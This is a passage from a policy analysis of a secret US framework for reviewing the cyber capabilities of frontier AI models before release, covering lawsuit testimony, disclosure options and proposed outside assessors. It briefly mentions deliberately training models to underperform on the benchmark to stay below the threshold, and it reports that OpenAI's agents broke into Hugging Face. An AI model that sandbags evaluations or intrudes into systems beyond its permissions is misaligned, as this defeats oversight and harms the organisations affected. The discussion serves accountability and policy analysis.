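The judge does not have to accept the government's description and can read the seven pages in private. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions. Hickok had warned in June that outsiders would be unable to obtain the benchmark criteria or results through freedom of information requests. So far they have not obtained the framework either, although the order did not classify it.

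### The case for secrecy

Secrecy stops developers from training on the test questions and makes it harder for them to train a model to fail the tests so that it stays below the threshold. Hickok points out that it also keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

Publishing a threshold has its own risks. It would show foreign governments roughly what level of hacking skill worries American officials. A developer could also split a product into versions that each score slightly below the threshold, or postpone an improvement until after the review. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing a rough range and reserving the right to review any model close to it.

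There is also a practical argument for keeping the framework private for a while. Officials wrote it in 60 days for a technology that changes every few months, and they may have wanted to correct mistakes before companies and courts treated the text as fixed. This argument weakened between August and December. Agencies also publish drafts and invite comments so that they can correct mistakes before a text is final.

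### What secrecy costs outsiders

The best evidence of harm comes from sworn statements in the lawsuit. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Rothrock (2026) describes the position of Legion, the litigation software company that lost access to Fable 5 in June. Switching to a different model sets Legion's development back by weeks. The company has to decide whether to move engineers from its products to backup systems in case it loses access to another model. Apart from Rothrock, its developers work in Canada, so it also needs to know whether officials might restrict access by nationality again.

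Investors have a similar problem. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Chavez (2026) says that secret rules favour established companies because start-ups have no government-relations staff and are not invited to private meetings. He built data companies under strict privacy laws in Europe and the United States, and says those laws were easier to work with because anyone could read them. Some of his companies existed because published rules had created a need for their products.

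Griff Bohm, an investor in companies that test AI systems, supports reviews before release but wants to see the rules. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes his testimony: "As long as it is known, a regulatory regime can be priced". A company that sells safety tests could design them to match the government's criteria if it knew them, but now it has to guess.

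Protect Democracy chose these witnesses, and none of them runs a company that develops frontier models. Their statements are good evidence of uncertainty among customers and investors, but do not show whether the framework puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. Publication might not solve Rothrock's main problem, because Commerce used export law to shut off Fable 5. Unless officials promised in the seven-page framework not to use those powers, Legion could still lose a model overnight after the framework is published.

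Josh Becker, a California state senator, told the court that legislators could not check whether a pending state bill on AI standards overlapped with the unpublished federal framework. The bill covered cybersecurity, model autonomy and the theft of model files. According to Protect Democracy, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, independent testers could not tell whether the government's review checked for that kind of behaviour.

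The risk of hidden favouritism also worries people who support testing. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, raised this concern in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* before seeing the final order.

### What officials could publish without revealing the test

The framework and the benchmark contain different kinds of information, and most arguments for secrecy concern the benchmark. The table lists their parts separately.

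| Part | Main risk of publishing it | What officials could release |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Developers train on them; adversaries learn what officials can detect | Nothing, or retired questions |
| Threshold | Developers aim just below it | A rough range or a description of the abilities it represents |
| Meaning of "state of the art" and "national security risk" | Adversaries learn the general areas of concern, many of which are already public | Definitions with examples |
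| Procedure, deadlines and decision-makers | Little | The full text |
| Trusted partners | Rivals learn customers' names; hackers learn whom to attack | Selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry |
| Decisions | Rivals learn about unreleased models | The model, length of review and outcome, after launch |

Some companies already disclose part of the information in the last row. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, Forlini reported, and OpenAI's Sam Altman confirmed the review of Astra. For models like these, an official list would reveal little that competitors don't already know.

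A list of decisions would make favouritism easier to detect, though only slowly. Suppose officials review ten similar models and delay six of them, including all four from developer A. **The figures are invented.** If the delays had nothing to do with who made the models, the chance that all four of A's models would be among the six is

C(6,4)/C(10,4) = 15/210 ≈ 7%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. That would be a reason to ask questions but not proof of bias, since A's models might have had worse safeguards. Officials would therefore need to publish a short reason for each delay as well as its length.

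According to Protect Democracy, CAISI's founding director, Jake Taylor, wants the government to go further and establish public, standardised testing tools, and thinks trusted, independent standards are worth the risk of disclosure. Public tools would let small developers check their own models before approaching officials. But some developers would train their models on them, so the NSA would still need private test questions for the final decision.

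### Research centres as outside assessors

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes that would keep the benchmark classified. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposals, wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centres under long-term government contracts. Liu names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
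- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have relationships with the agencies building the benchmark. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. This is an advantage over assessors whom a developer chooses and admits on its own terms.

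Liu bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. A cloud company usually hires an accredited assessor to check its service against published security requirements. A federal agency then uses the assessor's report to decide whether to approve the service, and other agencies can reuse the report instead of repeating the assessment.

| | FedRAMP | Liu's proposal for frontier models |
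|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Public | Classified benchmark |
| Assessor | Accredited private or nonprofit organisation | Federally funded research centre |
| Who normally pays the assessor | The cloud company | The government |
| Who decides | A federal agency | Cleared federal agencies |
| What the decision affects | Whether agencies can use the service | Whether a model is a covered frontier model |

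The main benefit would be a second technical opinion, since a research centre could find a broken test question, a scoring error or an unfair difference in testing conditions before the NSA director designates a model. Liu describes the centres as assessors of "evaluation standards" but also places them between developers and the deciding agencies, so they might check the benchmark, the models or both. If they checked only the models, a flaw in the benchmark would still affect every developer.

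An extra assessor takes time and resources, as Liu acknowledges. The government's 30 days of access begin only after a model is designated, and the order sets no deadline for designation. If a centre took three weeks to test a model and officials then used all 30 days, the first trusted partners would wait 51 days from the start of testing. A deadline for the assessor would prevent the new step from causing an open-ended delay.

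Liu considers the cost manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. But those staff have other work. If five developers each submitted a model every two months and each assessment took four weeks, the centres would need at least three teams working all year. They would also need enough computing power to run long tests on the largest models.

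The centres' independence from developers also doesn't make them independent of the government. The Pentagon funds all four, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be checking its own sponsor's test. Anthropic, which has spent much of the year in court against the Pentagon, might reasonably doubt that a Pentagon contractor was neutral. Officials could reduce the problem by giving the same model to two centres, keeping their work separate and publishing how often they agreed.

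Liu's proposal borrows from FedRAMP but leaves out its public requirements, which a cloud company can read and use to fix its service before paying for an assessment. Under Liu's plan, an AI developer would get a more reliable result but still could not prepare for the test unless officials also published an approximate threshold.

### Published criteria for trusted partners

Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the directors of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", meaning that an organisation would qualify because of what it does, not because of its connections in Washington. For instance, a company that runs part of the electricity grid might qualify, as might a small nonprofit that maintains software used by thousands of hospitals.

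This would be cheaper than appointing assessors and would not reveal anything about the benchmark. It would also help some applicants by refusing them. Legion, for example, makes software for lawyers, so it might learn that it does not qualify and stop wondering whether its competitors got in the same way.

A test of function alone would admit too many organisations. The United States has thousands of banks and tens of thousands of water systems, and a developer cannot safely give them all early access to a hacking-capable model. NIST would have to rank them or require a capable security team, which could exclude the rural hospitals that the June order is meant to help. The test would also not screen for who owns or influences an organisation. The South Korean telecoms company that worried officials before the June shutdown might have passed, since telephone networks are critical infrastructure.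 The criteria would therefore also need security conditions and a rule for allied governments and foreign companies.

The other agencies would also need to use the criteria NIST published. The June order gives NIST only an advisory role, and the October index suggests that ONCD handles the partner lists. If ONCD could approve an organisation that failed the criteria, or reject a qualifying one without giving a reason, publishing the criteria would do little to prevent favouritism.
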